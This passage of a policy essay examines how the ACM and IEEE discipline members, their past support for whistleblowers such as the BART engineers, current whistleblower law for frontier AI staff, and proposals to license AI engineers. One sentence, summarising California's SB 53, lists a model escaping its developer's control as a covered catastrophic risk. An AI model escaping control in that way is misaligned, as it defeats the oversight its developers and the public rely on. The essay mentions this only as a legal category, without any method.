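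Publication cases are much more common, and the ACM reports on them in more detail. The annual counts in ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* are lower than the article's "about 100". There were 58 new complaints in the 2022 financial year, 36 in 2023, 66 in 2024 and 82 in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 62 concerned authorship, which includes plagiarism. Of the 376 complaints since 2017, the ACM dismissed 95 and has resolved 183, finding a violation in 115. Complaints that it did not dismiss took nearly eight months on average. The ACM appears to publish no similar table for Code complaints. In the annual report for 2023–24, Wolf mentions "dozens of meetings" about complaints but gives no number of cases.

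Less is public about the IEEE, which appears to publish no yearly count of complaints. Its bylaws do let the directors tell members about an expulsion, suspension or censure. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension of a Senior Member under the part of the code about how members treat other people. The IEEE could choose to publish complaint numbers, as at least one other scientific society does. The American Physical Society's *2025 Ethics Report* shows complaints rising from 17 to 33, which the society attributes to a stronger culture of speaking up.

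Neither society seems to have publicly described a case concerning the safety of a product. The ACM's disclosure committee describes an expulsion that followed "gross scientific misconduct". The same investigation exposed a ring of researchers who had colluded in peer review, the process by which experts decide which papers to publish. These were serious offences against the ACM's own publishing.

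Access to evidence partly explains the pattern. In a plagiarism case, the ACM holds both papers and can compare them with software, and in a collusion case it has the reviews. But if a member approves the release of an unsafe AI model, the evidence is on a company's servers, and the ACM has no right to see it.

### A complaint against the manager

Suppose a manager orders the release of a model that failed a bioweapons test, and an engineer wants to report the manager to the IEEE. The IEEE can decline her report before the release because it concerns a future issue, or afterward because it concerns a member's employer. In either case, it can do so without reading the test results. She can't report the company instead, because a report has to name individuals.

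The ACM could at least consider her complaint, provided the manager is a member. She would cite Principle 2.5, on extraordinary care with machine learning, and attach what evidence she could. The complaint would most likely not get past the chair, who could decline it because a frontier developer has a substantial interest in a dispute about its own product, or wait for the company to finish an internal review. If people were hurt and a government began to investigate, the chair would have another reason to wait, so the procedure is likely to be slowest in the most important cases.

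If the chair goes ahead anyway, the manager gets a copy of the complaint and can probably guess who wrote it. Retaliation against someone who complains in good faith is inconsistent with the Code, but the engineer's remedy at the ACM is to file a second complaint under the same procedure. She would also have to keep the proceedings confidential, and telling a journalist about them could itself violate the Code.

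The inquiry would then need evidence. The ACM can ask the company for its test results but cannot compel it to produce them. The manager would answer that the company reassesses the model every week, as the Code allows. The inquiry could take up to six months. A Council hearing would follow at one of the next two regular meetings that allow 30 days' notice, and then perhaps an appeal. A final decision could easily take a year. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the ACM's procedure gives it no way to delay a release in the meantime.

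A complaint about dishonesty would be more likely to succeed. If an ACM member signs a public report stating that the model passed its tests, and outside testers show that it could not have, most of the evidence is public, so COPE's chair could open the case without an insider's help. The main difficulty would be showing that one person was responsible for the false statement, because companies tend to publish such reports under the company's name or a long list of contributors. The Publications Board has far more experience of investigations, but ACM policy limits it to claims about ACM publications, which excludes a report on a company's own website.

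### Expulsion and exclusion

Expulsion from the ACM does not stop a member from working, whereas a doctor found to have committed serious misconduct can lose their licence and career. Expulsion therefore has to work mainly through the message it sends, and an American Society of Civil Engineers case described by Hoke (2023) shows how limited its effect can be. The society reserves expulsion for the gravest misconduct, to tell the member and the profession that it will not tolerate such behaviour. In this case, its conduct committee found that a member had violated the code but sent him a letter instead of pursuing formal discipline, because he had retired more than 15 years earlier and the committee thought the message would mean little to him.

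The manager at a frontier developer is in much the same position as someone who has retired. Colleagues who don't belong to the ACM are unlikely to notice the expulsion or to think worse of the manager for it. It is hard to picture the manager paying $100,000 to avoid being expelled.

Exclusion from the society's activities takes away more. According to SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group for human-computer interaction, the ACM can stop a person from publishing, reviewing, attending events, organising conferences or holding office. It can also revoke a senior grade of membership and make someone ineligible for awards. Some bans last for life, and a publishing ban may cover one conference series or every ACM publication. A ban on attendance alone has a limited effect, because the person can still write papers and have a co-author present them.

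These bans can also apply to non-members, who cannot be expelled. The harassment policy covers non-members at ACM events, and the publication rules apply to all authors, members or not. The ACM records penalties in a database that organisers check before they appoint someone. In nearly a year of use, organisers made close to 400,000 queries and never found anyone trying to take a role that a penalty barred them from. The disclosure committee sees this as good evidence that people comply voluntarily.

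The ACM has also imposed long bans. It barred one conference organiser from its venues for 25 years for manipulating the references in other people's papers to cite the organiser's own work. It barred a professor for a year after students used generative AI to produce a reference list that nobody checked. These are heavy penalties for academics, whose promotions and grants depend on publishing.

The ACM's sanctions would also worry some staff at frontier developers. A research scientist may want to return to a university or win a prize, and the most eminent, who don't need more money, might mind losing a fellowship more than paying a fine. But a researcher banned by the ACM can still publish at NeurIPS and the other big machine-learning conferences, and the IEEE keeps a separate database of violations. The executive who approves a release may never have written a paper, so a publishing ban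 may not matter to them. In some of the collusion cases, the ACM also told the person's employer. That could ruin a university researcher's career, but it would probably do less harm to an executive whose employer wanted the release.

Publicity would probably harm the manager most. If the ACM published a finding that a named executive had released a dangerous model in breach of the Code, it would reach journalists, regulators and potential recruits, including those who had never considered joining the society. Publicity is also the penalty that the societies are most reluctant to use.

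### Reasons for restraint

The ACM's disclosure committee explained this reluctance but argued for somewhat more openness. Its draft policy would have kept minor violations almost entirely private. In more serious cases, the ACM could have told the member's employer and the leaders of the affected research community who had broken the rules and what the penalty was. Even this was more than professional societies normally disclose. A law firm that reviewed the draft concluded that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant", that the ACM had no duty to name known harassers, and that its existing rules already allowed disclosure in cases of serious harm. The committee consulted members until the spring of 2023, though Wolf lists the consultation as running until March 2024 and doesn't say whether the ACM adopted the policy.

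Legal risk is a good reason for a society to be careful about naming people, but a weaker reason not to investigate them, because it can reach a finding without publishing it. In the Wu case, the court asked whether the IEEE had followed its own procedures and reached a rational conclusion, and did not decide for itself what the statements meant. Decades earlier, Unger (1987), a computer scientist at Columbia University, considered whether employers would sue societies that defended ethical engineers. He concluded in *Would Helping Ethical Professionals Get Professional Societies Into Trouble?* that well-conducted support was highly unlikely to damage a society.

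A frontier developer would still be a more dangerous opponent for the ACM than most members. In the second half of 2022, the ACM spent over $125,000 on legal and investigative fees, and volunteers also put in many hours. A contested case about an AI model, with expert witnesses on both sides and a company paying the manager's lawyers, could cost several times as much. The ACM could afford one such case from its revenue, but finding volunteers to run it would be harder.

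The committee's second reason was fairness. It had seen careers suffer because others merely suspected an investigation, and communities had shunned offenders far beyond the official penalty. The release case raises another fairness problem, because nobody has defined what "extraordinary care" with a machine learning system requires. A manager who thought weekly reassessment was enough could reasonably object to expulsion under a standard that COPE first spelled out in its verdict. The society could meet this objection by publishing specific guidance before enforcing it.

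The committee also preferred remediation. According to Communications of the ACM, the goal in all but the most severe cases is for violators to learn their lesson and return as useful members of the community. That suits a student who has copied a paragraph. It might even suit the manager, because a promise to finish the tests before the next launch would do more for safety than an expulsion. However, the manager could not keep that promise without the company's agreement, and under the ACM's rules the public would not be told about it.

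One part of the draft policy carried little of this risk. Under it, the ACM would have published yearly totals for each type of complaint and, for violations above the minor level, the nature of the offence, the rough date, the venue and the policy broken. The law firm warned that people familiar with a case can sometimes identify the person from the details, so the summaries would need care. But the ACM already publishes short anonymous accounts of plagiarism cases and their penalties. Similar accounts of complaints under the Code would show whether anyone has ever complained about an unsafe system and how COPE responded. Even one such decision would give engineers a more exact idea of what "extraordinary care" means than the Code does now.

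## Advice and support for whistleblowers

A computing society can help an employee who reports her company, even if it cannot punish the company itself. This help matters most for detecting violations, because outsiders learn of a failed safety test mainly when a whistleblower tells someone with the power to act. An engineer who reports that her employer is about to release a model that failed its bioweapons test could lose her job and her shares, and might be sued.

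A professional society could help a whistleblower in four ways. Before she acts, it could advise her on what her contract, her code of ethics and the law allow. It could pay for a lawyer and replace some of her salary. It could have independent experts examine her concern, and if they judged it sound, their finding would make it harder for managers to dismiss her as a troublemaker. If the company fired her and she sued, the society could also file an amicus brief supporting her, which is a written argument from a body that is not a party to the case. Between 1975 and 1997 the IEEE provided advice, technical findings and one brief, and drew up plans for a fund. It now appears to offer none of these to members in dispute with an employer.

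### The BART engineers

The IEEE's involvement began with Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the public railway around San Francisco, which planned to run its trains automatically. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* recounts how the three BART engineers named in its title lost confidence in the project. Hjortsvang wrote five memos to his superiors, the earliest in April 1969, and predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee's managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker".

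Late in 1971 the three engineers took their concerns to Daniel Helix, one of BART's directors, who told the rest of the board and then the press. The board sided with management in February 1972. Managers identified the engineers, told them on 3 March to resign or be fired, and dismissed them without written reasons when they refused. That October, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, the control system failed and a train overran Fremont station, injuring several people. Several independent studies later broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns.

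The California Society of Professional Engineers, to which Bruder belonged, was the first society to help. BART's top management refused to meet its representatives, but the society investigated anyway and sent a report of its technical findings to the state senate in June 1972. The legislature used that report as the starting point for its own inquiry into the railway. The society's findings did little for the engineers, whom the legislature's report never mentioned.

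The IEEE became involved later. In March 1974 its Committee on Social Implications of Technology, in which Unger was a leading figure, called on the IEEE to support engineers whose ethical conduct had put their jobs at risk. According to The Institute, the committee's suggestions included mediation, investigation, litigation and public condemnation of unfair employers.

On 9 January 1975 the IEEE filed an amicus brief in the engineers' $885,000 lawsuit against BART. The IEEE took no position on the facts, but asked the court to rule that evidence about professional ethics was admissible and that every engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect public safety. An employer who fired an engineer wholly or substantially for carrying out that duty would then breach the contract. The IEEE wanted the principle to cover both public and private employers, according to ETHW's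 *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a memoir by Walter Elden, a retired engineer who later served on the IEEE's conduct committee.

BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000. IEEE Spectrum credits the brief for the settlement, which the timing supports but does not prove. The engineers accepted less than a tenth of what they had sought because they were short of money and unsure of winning. They had also weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention, a mistake that a good adviser in 1971 could have warned them against.

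Because the case settled, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument. Unger points to a 1980 case as the next step. New Jersey's highest court accepted in that case that a professional code of ethics can sometimes limit an employer's right to fire an employee. However, it ruled against the plaintiff, Grace Pierce, a doctor who had objected to testing a drug.

### Virginia Edgerton and the Member Conduct Committee

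In the spring of 1977 Virginia Edgerton, a systems analyst for New York City, learned that a new system for prosecutors would run on the same computer that dispatched police cars to emergencies. She feared the extra load would slow dispatching. According to Unger's *Virginia Edgerton*, her supervisor told her to drop the matter and gave no technical reason. She asked the IEEE for help that June, when it had no formal way of evaluating such cases, as the abstract of *Reports on IEEE's first ethics case* (1978) records. After her supervisor rejected a memo calling for a study, she sent it to the senior officials who oversaw the project, and the project director fired her.

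An IEEE working group under Unger investigated, and the new Member Conduct Committee reviewed its work. Both concluded that the IEEE's code fully justified what Edgerton had done. She had said only that somebody should find out whether the extra load would slow the police, so neither body had to decide whether it would. A consultant to the working group thought her position reasonable, since such questions are hard to answer. City officials said a study was under way, but they cited no report and named nobody working on it. The city never put the second system on that computer, for reasons that remain unclear.

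A narrow finding of this kind would suit a frontier model. Experts might need months and a company's secret data to determine whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. They could decide much faster and with much less information whether a careful developer would run another test before release.

The Member Conduct Committee's two roles, disciplining members and supporting them, were a compromise. Some IEEE directors had wanted only discipline, while the branch that represented American members had pressed for support as well. An IEEE (1979) newsletter described Edgerton as the first member to receive support under the new bylaw.

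The support brought her vindication and an award, but she did not get her job back and later founded a small data-processing company. Few engineers can have heard about the finding, because the newsletter of Unger's committee was the only IEEE periodical that printed the reports in full. Over the next 18 years, the Member Conduct Committee used its disciplinary powers once and did almost nothing to support engineers, probably because hardly anyone knew it offered support, Unger thinks.

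### The hotline and the proposed fund

The IEEE revived this work in the 1990s. A new Ethics Committee, which Unger chaired, opened a hotline in August 1996 with the Board's approval. IEEE staff answered routine questions and passed harder ones to committee members, who usually replied within a few days, mostly by email. These volunteers gave no legal advice, never told anyone what to do and did not speak for the IEEE. They heard from one or two people a week.

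Some of the cases were serious. An engineer who tested computer chips reported that managers had ordered false results to cheat the supplier. Another said that a hospital team, behind schedule on software for monitoring intensive-care patients, planned to catch up by testing less. The volunteers told some callers that they seemed to have been mistreated but would struggle to prove it, and would probably do better to look for another job. Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, acknowledges that the committee had not carefully investigated most of these stories and did not know how most of them ended.

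The hotline's best-known case involved Salvador Castro, who found that a misplaced valve in his company's breathing device for infants could expose them to dangerous pressure. The company fired him. Mal Benjamin, an IEEE member and medical engineer, met Castro and judged his concern valid. The Member Conduct Committee then persuaded the IEEE's leaders to support Castro and to enter his case when it reached the courts. The IEEE appears never to have filed a brief for him. On an undated web page that lists awards up to 2003, it describes the BART brief as the only one it had filed, although it had approved several others for cases that were not yet ready.

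Elden (2015) notes in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* that the IEEE supported the engineers in the BART, Edgerton and Castro cases only after they had lost their jobs. Unger wanted earlier and quieter intervention. He argued that an employer finds it much harder to dismiss an engineer's concerns once a large organisation shows an interest in them, and he thought this might have helped everyone in the intensive-care case. His argument is plausible, but the IEEE never tried this kind of intervention often enough to test it.

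The Ethics Committee also designed a support fund for engineers whose careers suffered because they had followed the code, whether or not they belonged to the IEEE. Members would finance it through voluntary contributions. In 1996, just before the proposal went to the Board, the IEEE's lawyer raised a tax problem. American charities must not let insiders use their money for private benefit, which is called private inurement, and he saw a small chance that the tax authority would view the fund as a case of it. He suggested asking for a ruling in advance, at a cost of $5,000 to $10,000. The committee agreed, but then heard the objection that the request might prompt the tax authority to examine the IEEE's other activities and find unrelated violations. The lawyer shared this concern. When the committee asked him for a solution, he answered that nobody had authorised him to do further work on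 the matter, and the fund never opened.

Unger replied that the American Association of University Professors, a charity of the same legal type, had run such a fund for more than 40 years without any challenge to its tax status. The comparison is a good one, but charities must also avoid giving too much private benefit to outsiders, so the IEEE would have needed clear criteria for choosing whom to help. Still, a ruling for $10,000 was a cheap way to settle the question.

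### Why the hotline closed

The hotline lasted a year. In July 1997 the IEEE's Insurance Committee recommended closing it as too risky, and in August the Executive Committee closed it without hearing from the Ethics Committee. The fullest account comes from Unger, a party to the dispute who chaired the committee that ran the hotline and had answered many of the calls himself.

The lawyers feared that someone would sue the IEEE over advice from the hotline. Unger asked organisations with more experience whether that had happened to them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had about as many members as the IEEE, took over 7,000 calls a year on its ethics hotline and over 50,000 on a separate line for tax questions. It reported no lawsuits over either line. The professors' association had advised academics about problems at work for decades, also without being sued.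 The American Civil Liberties Union answered tens of thousands of requests for help a year, and no caller had ever sued it.

These figures make the lawyers' fear look exaggerated. Even at two contacts a week, the IEEE would have needed more than 65 years to handle as many as the accountants' ethics line handled in one year. But an accountant who asks how to apply a rule is less likely to start a dispute than an engineer who accuses an employer of endangering babies, and the engineer's employer might sue. The Civil Liberties Union's assurance covered only callers, not employers. The professors' association is the closest match to the IEEE, since it also advised people in dispute with their employers, and it reported no lawsuits of any kind.

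Insurance could have covered much of the remaining risk. IEEE staff had begun routine negotiations for it when the Executive Committee told them to stop. In September 1997 the Executive Committee appointed a task force to review the Ethics Committee's work, and the task force prompted the Insurance Committee to obtain two bids. The rates were modest, about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover, or roughly $50 to $100 per contact. In February 1998 the task force recommended reopening the hotline immediately.

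The treasurer replied that the policies were unsatisfactory, without explaining why, and that the lawyers considered the hotline too risky. The vice-president for technical activities suggested that the Ethics Committee's bylaw might not allow a hotline, although the Board that passed the bylaw had also approved the hotline. The president then made Unger leave the room while the lawyer spoke. The Executive Committee rejected the task force's recommendations, and Unger could not obtain a copy of its report.

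Unger also learned that the IEEE had no outside liability insurance for its work on technical standards, because insurers considered the work so risky that they charged excessive premiums. The IEEE kept producing standards anyway, so legal risk alone doesn't explain the decision. The leadership must also have thought the hotline less worth the risk than the standards work.

The IEEE appears never to have published its reasons for restricting advice and support. In 2017 a group of volunteers that included Unger, Elden and a former IEEE president repeatedly asked the executive director and governance staff to justify the restrictions. They received no answer, according to their article in The Institute. Elden recalls that Wally Read, the IEEE's president in 1996, objected to getting involved in disputes with employers at a 1998 meeting of the Member Conduct Committee. That objection is the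 closest thing to a statement of principle. Elden suspects that leaders with a business background wanted to protect employers.

The case for Read's position is stronger than his critics allow. An engineer's boss may also belong to the IEEE. Elden believes a director forced him out of a job in 1974 for promoting professional ethics, and that director was a Senior Member. A society that backs one member against another may lose the second, and it has to judge between them without any power to obtain the employer's documents. These are good reasons to be cautious about technical findings and court briefs, but not to refuse someone a confidential conversation.

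### What the societies offer now

The IEEE later made the closure a rule. Elden reports that in 2005 the Board added a sentence to the operating manual of what is now the Ethics and Member Conduct Committee, barring the committee from "employee-employer disputes". When Elden asked whether this applied only to union matters, a senior staff manager told him it also covered professional and ethical disputes. The bylaw that stopped the committee from inviting complaints also forbade it to "provide advice to individuals".

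Yet the procedure for supporting members stayed in force. *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs* (Elden, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) reproduces it in full. A member had to send a notarised statement within two years of the incident, naming the employer and the relevant parts of the code. The committee had 120 days to investigate and would pass a request with merit to the Board. If it contacted the employer, it had to state that it did not intend to engage in collective bargaining. The committee, however, was not allowed to get involved in disputes with employers. Elden and colleagues argue that this restriction was invalid because it contradicted higher-ranking IEEE rules.

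The IEEE later considered reversing course. The Institute (2019) reported that one subcommittee was developing policies on ethics advice and support, and that another would consider appointing an ombudsperson and creating a whistleblower programme. The rules of the current reporting line suggest that little came of this. The IEEE still turns away concerns about employers and warns that the line cannot handle urgent safety issues. Yet under the IEEE (2020) code, each member promises to support colleagues in following it, a duty that the organisation itself avoids.

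The ACM appears never to have run a comparable hotline or fund. Its Code sensibly advises assessing the situation carefully before blowing the whistle, but an engineer days away from a launch needs someone to help her make that assessment. COPE can answer her questions about the Code, but it doesn't provide a lawyer, a salary or an expert witness.

### Legal protection for frontier staff

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them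 were not yet regulated.

In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A professional society could have volunteered to be that organisation, but neither the ACM nor the IEEE appears to have done so.

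California has since turned part of the letter into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

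SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the act for counting only dangers that arise in specified ways, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control. The paper recommends protecting reports of any serious danger to public safety, as New York's general whistleblower law does.

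A model that fails a bioweapons test poses one of the dangers that SB 53 covers, but whether the act protects an engineer who reports it may depend on her job. The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the testing team qualifies, but an engineer who moves model files onto the public servers may not, and might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Ganz and Koch want protection to extend to contractors, former employees and the staff of outside testing organisations. They also warn that where the law doesn't clearly protect reports made as part of someone's normal duties, an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was merely doing the job.

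A whistleblower with a strong legal claim may still face financial risk. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar rewards. Existing statutes do not explicitly protect pay in this form, though Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover it. An engineer on a work visa could also lose the right to stay in the country, which would make it harder to pursue a claim.

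The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even where the company has broken no law. The bill appears not to have passed, and in July 2026 Ganz and Koch were still calling for legislation to protect such reports.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. Ganz and Koch describe it as the first in the world to specialise in AI. People who report breaches of the AI Act were due to gain EU protection against retaliation in August 2026. The EU's whistleblowing directive also requires reports to be acknowledged within seven days and given substantive feedback within three months. An engineer in San Francisco can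 send the office a report, but it is doubtful how far European law would protect her from an employer in California.

Independent groups have started to provide some of the help that the IEEE once gave or planned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, offers defence grants and lists lawyers who handle AI cases, some of whom work for free. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The employee and the service choose the experts together. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people have used these services, so their reach is hard to judge.

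### The missing technical finding

| Kind of help | From the ACM or the IEEE | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | General guidance in the codes; the IEEE refers members to their own lawyer | Specialist lawyers and anonymous expert consultation |
| Money | None | Defence grants; compensation if a retaliation claim succeeds |
| Technical finding | None in recent decades | Private expert opinions |
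| Argument in court | One brief, in 1975 | Any group that obtains the court's permission |

Whistleblowers most lack a technical finding that they could show to other people. An anonymous consultation can tell an engineer whether her worry is reasonable, but it does not let her show a court or a journalist that a recognised body examined her case and agreed with her, as Edgerton could. A lawyer cannot fill this gap either, because judges and officials may need expert help to interpret a bioweapons test. Ganz and Koch warn that agencies may respond weakly to disclosures about AI unless they employ technical experts or have ready access to them.

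The ACM and the IEEE have contact with many such experts, and no frontier developer owns either society. But SB 53 protects only reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company. An engineer who sent either society her company's test results could therefore be in breach of her confidentiality agreement without the act's protection.

A society could avoid this problem by working with the authorities that may lawfully receive her report. It could keep a list of qualified experts with no financial ties to frontier developers and offer it to the attorney general's office, which would ask those experts to assess the evidence. The list might be short, since many leading researchers work for these companies, own their shares or take their funding. The society would also need to arrange insurance for the experts, and the IEEE's experience suggests doing so before the first case.

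Such an assessment would probably come too late to stop a launch. The IEEE's procedure allowed 120 days for an investigation, and the reports on Edgerton's case appeared a year after she had asked for help. A society could act sooner by answering general questions before any dispute begins, such as whether a developer should release a model whose safeguards block most but not all dangerous requests. It wouldn't need company secrets to answer them. An engineer who learned on Friday that a model would be released on Monday could show her manager the published answer that day.

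## Licensing and certifying the people who build AI

Published guidance would help an engineer argue with her manager about a release, while a licence could make the release depend on her signature. Many civil engineering designs already require an engineer's signature, and an engineer who signs a dangerous design can lose the right to sign others. Several scholars and societies want something similar for AI. Texas opened its engineering licence to software engineers in 1998 with almost no effect, and the reasons it failed suggest what an AI licence would need.

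### Licence, title and certificate

A licence is the state's permission to do a kind of work, and anyone who does the work without one breaks the law. Where only a title is protected, such as "engineer", unqualified people may do the work but may not use the title. A certificate is a recognised body's statement that a person met certain criteria. People without one may still do the work and use the occupation's name, and employers are free to ignore certificates.

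| | What people without it may not do | Example | What someone who loses it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The work | Designing a public bridge | The right to do the work |
| Protected title | Use the name | "Engineer" in Canada | The name |
| Certificate | Claim to hold it | BCS's Chartered IT Professional | The credential |

People can fight hard over a professional title without making anything safer. In the late 1990s, two Canadian engineering bodies sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for teaching "software engineering" outside its engineering college. The university later gave up the term, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Who are you calling a software engineer?*, but the national body kept objecting to people in industry using it without engineering accreditation. At Rice University in Texas, professors renamed their software engineering course "software construction",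 presumably without changing what students learned.

American engineering law restricts both the practice of engineering and the title of engineer. Under the *Texas Engineering Practice Act*, for example, only licence holders may practise engineering or call themselves engineers, unless an exemption applies.

### The engineer's seal

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, promotes a model licensing law to the states. According to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM, candidates need an accredited degree, four years of acceptable experience and recommendations from licensed engineers. They must also pass an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering and a later exam on principles and practice. They can then call themselves Professional Engineers and stamp a design with a personal seal, beside their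 signature, to show that they take responsibility for it. When a state agency has to approve a design, only the person who authorises it needs a licence, even if hundreds of others worked on it.

The duties that come with the seal are stricter than any in the ACM's Code. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026) make it misconduct to knowingly seal a document or product whose use may endanger the public. An engineer who sees a dangerous decision must first warn the people involved. If she judges that a risk remains, she must report any negligence or misconduct to the board or the authorities. She may also reveal her employer's confidential information when keeping it secret would threaten public health or safety, while the ACM's Code gives her much less freedom to disclose it.

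The board can fine an engineer up to $5,000 per violation, counting each day as a separate violation, and can suspend or revoke her licence. Engineers must answer the board's written questions within 21 days. If an engineer's continued practice is an imminent threat to the public, the board must suspend her, and can do so before any hearing. A preliminary hearing must follow within 14 days and a final one within 61, whereas a complaint to the ACM could easily take a year.

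These rules do not cover most engineers who work for companies, because nearly every state has an industrial exemption. The Texas act exempts a company's own staff when they research, design or produce its products, and it expressly counts computer software as a product. An engineer employed by a company in Austin to train its frontier model would not need a licence. The exemption helps explain why, in 2001, about 40 per cent of American civil engineers held licences but only 10 per cent of electrical engineers did.

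Despite the Texas exemption, the board may require, by rule, that licensed engineers design and seal certain manufactured products that the public uses, if public safety makes this necessary. The same section treats software as a manufactured product, so the board could try to require a seal on a frontier model without a new law. It appears never to have used this power for software, and a court might well doubt that legislators meant it to cover chatbots. The power also wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally. Still, the proposals for licensing AI engineers seem to have overlooked this legal starting point.

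### Texas, the ACM and the software exam

In June 1998, the Texas board became the first state board to recognise software engineering as a licensed discipline. It asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society for help with the exams. The two societies had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, and had just set up a permanent joint committee for that purpose.

In March 1999 the ACM appointed a panel to advise it on licensing. The panel asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, and they answered, "To assure the public safety." *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that the panel agreed no licence possible at the time could do that. Software had no equivalent of a building code, and nobody knew how to write a test that would show who was fit to declare a program sound. The Texas scheme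 would also leave out the employees who wrote most safety-critical software, because it would apply only to consultants.

The ACM Council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing "at this time" as premature and ineffective. The panel had been divided. Some members thought licensing was inevitable and wanted the ACM to help do it well, and some hoped that an early start would make the field mature. The majority feared that the ACM's help would give people false confidence that someone knew how to guarantee safe software. The ACM also asked the Texas board to remove its name from the board's website. That December the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, ran two columns in favour of licensing. In one of them, *Licensing Software Engineers*, Dennis Frailey argued that the question was political, so nobody could prove one answer right.

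In June 2000 the Council withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become a vehicle for licensing. It gave Communications of the ACM two main reasons for opposing licensing. First, a software engineer could get a licence only by becoming a Professional Engineer, which meant passing an exam on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Second, the public would take the licence as an authoritative assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, which the field knew too little to promise.

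A task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two specialists in software safety, detailed the practical objections for the ACM. Examiners revised a licensing exam about every three years, which was too slow for computing. They had adopted multiple-choice questions because of legal challenges from failed candidates, but such questions are a poor test of judgment about a dangerous system. The pass mark measured minimal competence. The most damaging objection was again the exemption, because "virtually everyone" who wrote safety-critical software would fall outside the law. The task force concluded unanimously that licensing would be neither practical nor effective.

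The IEEE Computer Society instead formed a consortium with IEEE-USA, NSPE and the Texas board to develop a software exam with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that state boards use. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), Texas licensed some software engineers on experience alone until 2006, then required candidates to take an exam in another discipline. The consortium began its campaign with NCEES in 2007, and the software exam opened in 2013.

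NCEES counted only 81 candidates over the exam's first five annual sittings, and 19 people registered for the sixth, in April 2018. Its policy is to review any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates from its own jurisdictions at two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board accepted a committee's advice to stop offering the exam, and the last sitting took place in April 2019.

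The ACM's opposition probably had little to do with licensing's failure to spread, since the exam later had the full support of the other big computing society and still failed. Two Rice professors who had opposed licensing did give the ACM much of the credit. Four years after the Texas decision, they reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it had had "practically no effect" and that no student had asked them about it.

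Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, gave NSPE a better explanation of why so few people took the software exam. Few software graduates took the fundamentals exam, which they had to pass first, and candidates had little to gain because state boards were not regulating software work. IEEE-USA also blames the fundamentals exam, and suggests that software engineers who can pass it take the computer engineering exam instead. The exemption cannot fully explain the low numbers, because chemical engineers employed by manufacturers can be exempt too, and 317 people took the chemical engineering exam for the first time in April 2017, against 15 for software. But chemical engineering, unlike software, had an established route to a licence and some practitioners who needed one.

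### Four proposals for AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for licensing AI engineers. Sharma (2025) starts from the premise that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help diagnose patients and predict the disease's spread, some of them in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools. None of the tools was ready for real patients, but some hospitals had already used them.

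The second premise is that governments and courts cannot fix this by themselves, because legislators lack the expertise and speed to prescribe good engineering, and lawsuits come after the damage. The third is that engineers know what is wrong and have interests of their own, so a rule that binds them personally would let them resist their employers. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) compares them with hospital doctors, whose employer can cut its budget but cannot order them to commit malpractice.

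Sharma wants legislation that bars unlicensed people from building commercial AI. A body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write binding practice guidelines and decide what counts as building AI. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a tribunal with the power to revoke licences, and people harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice.

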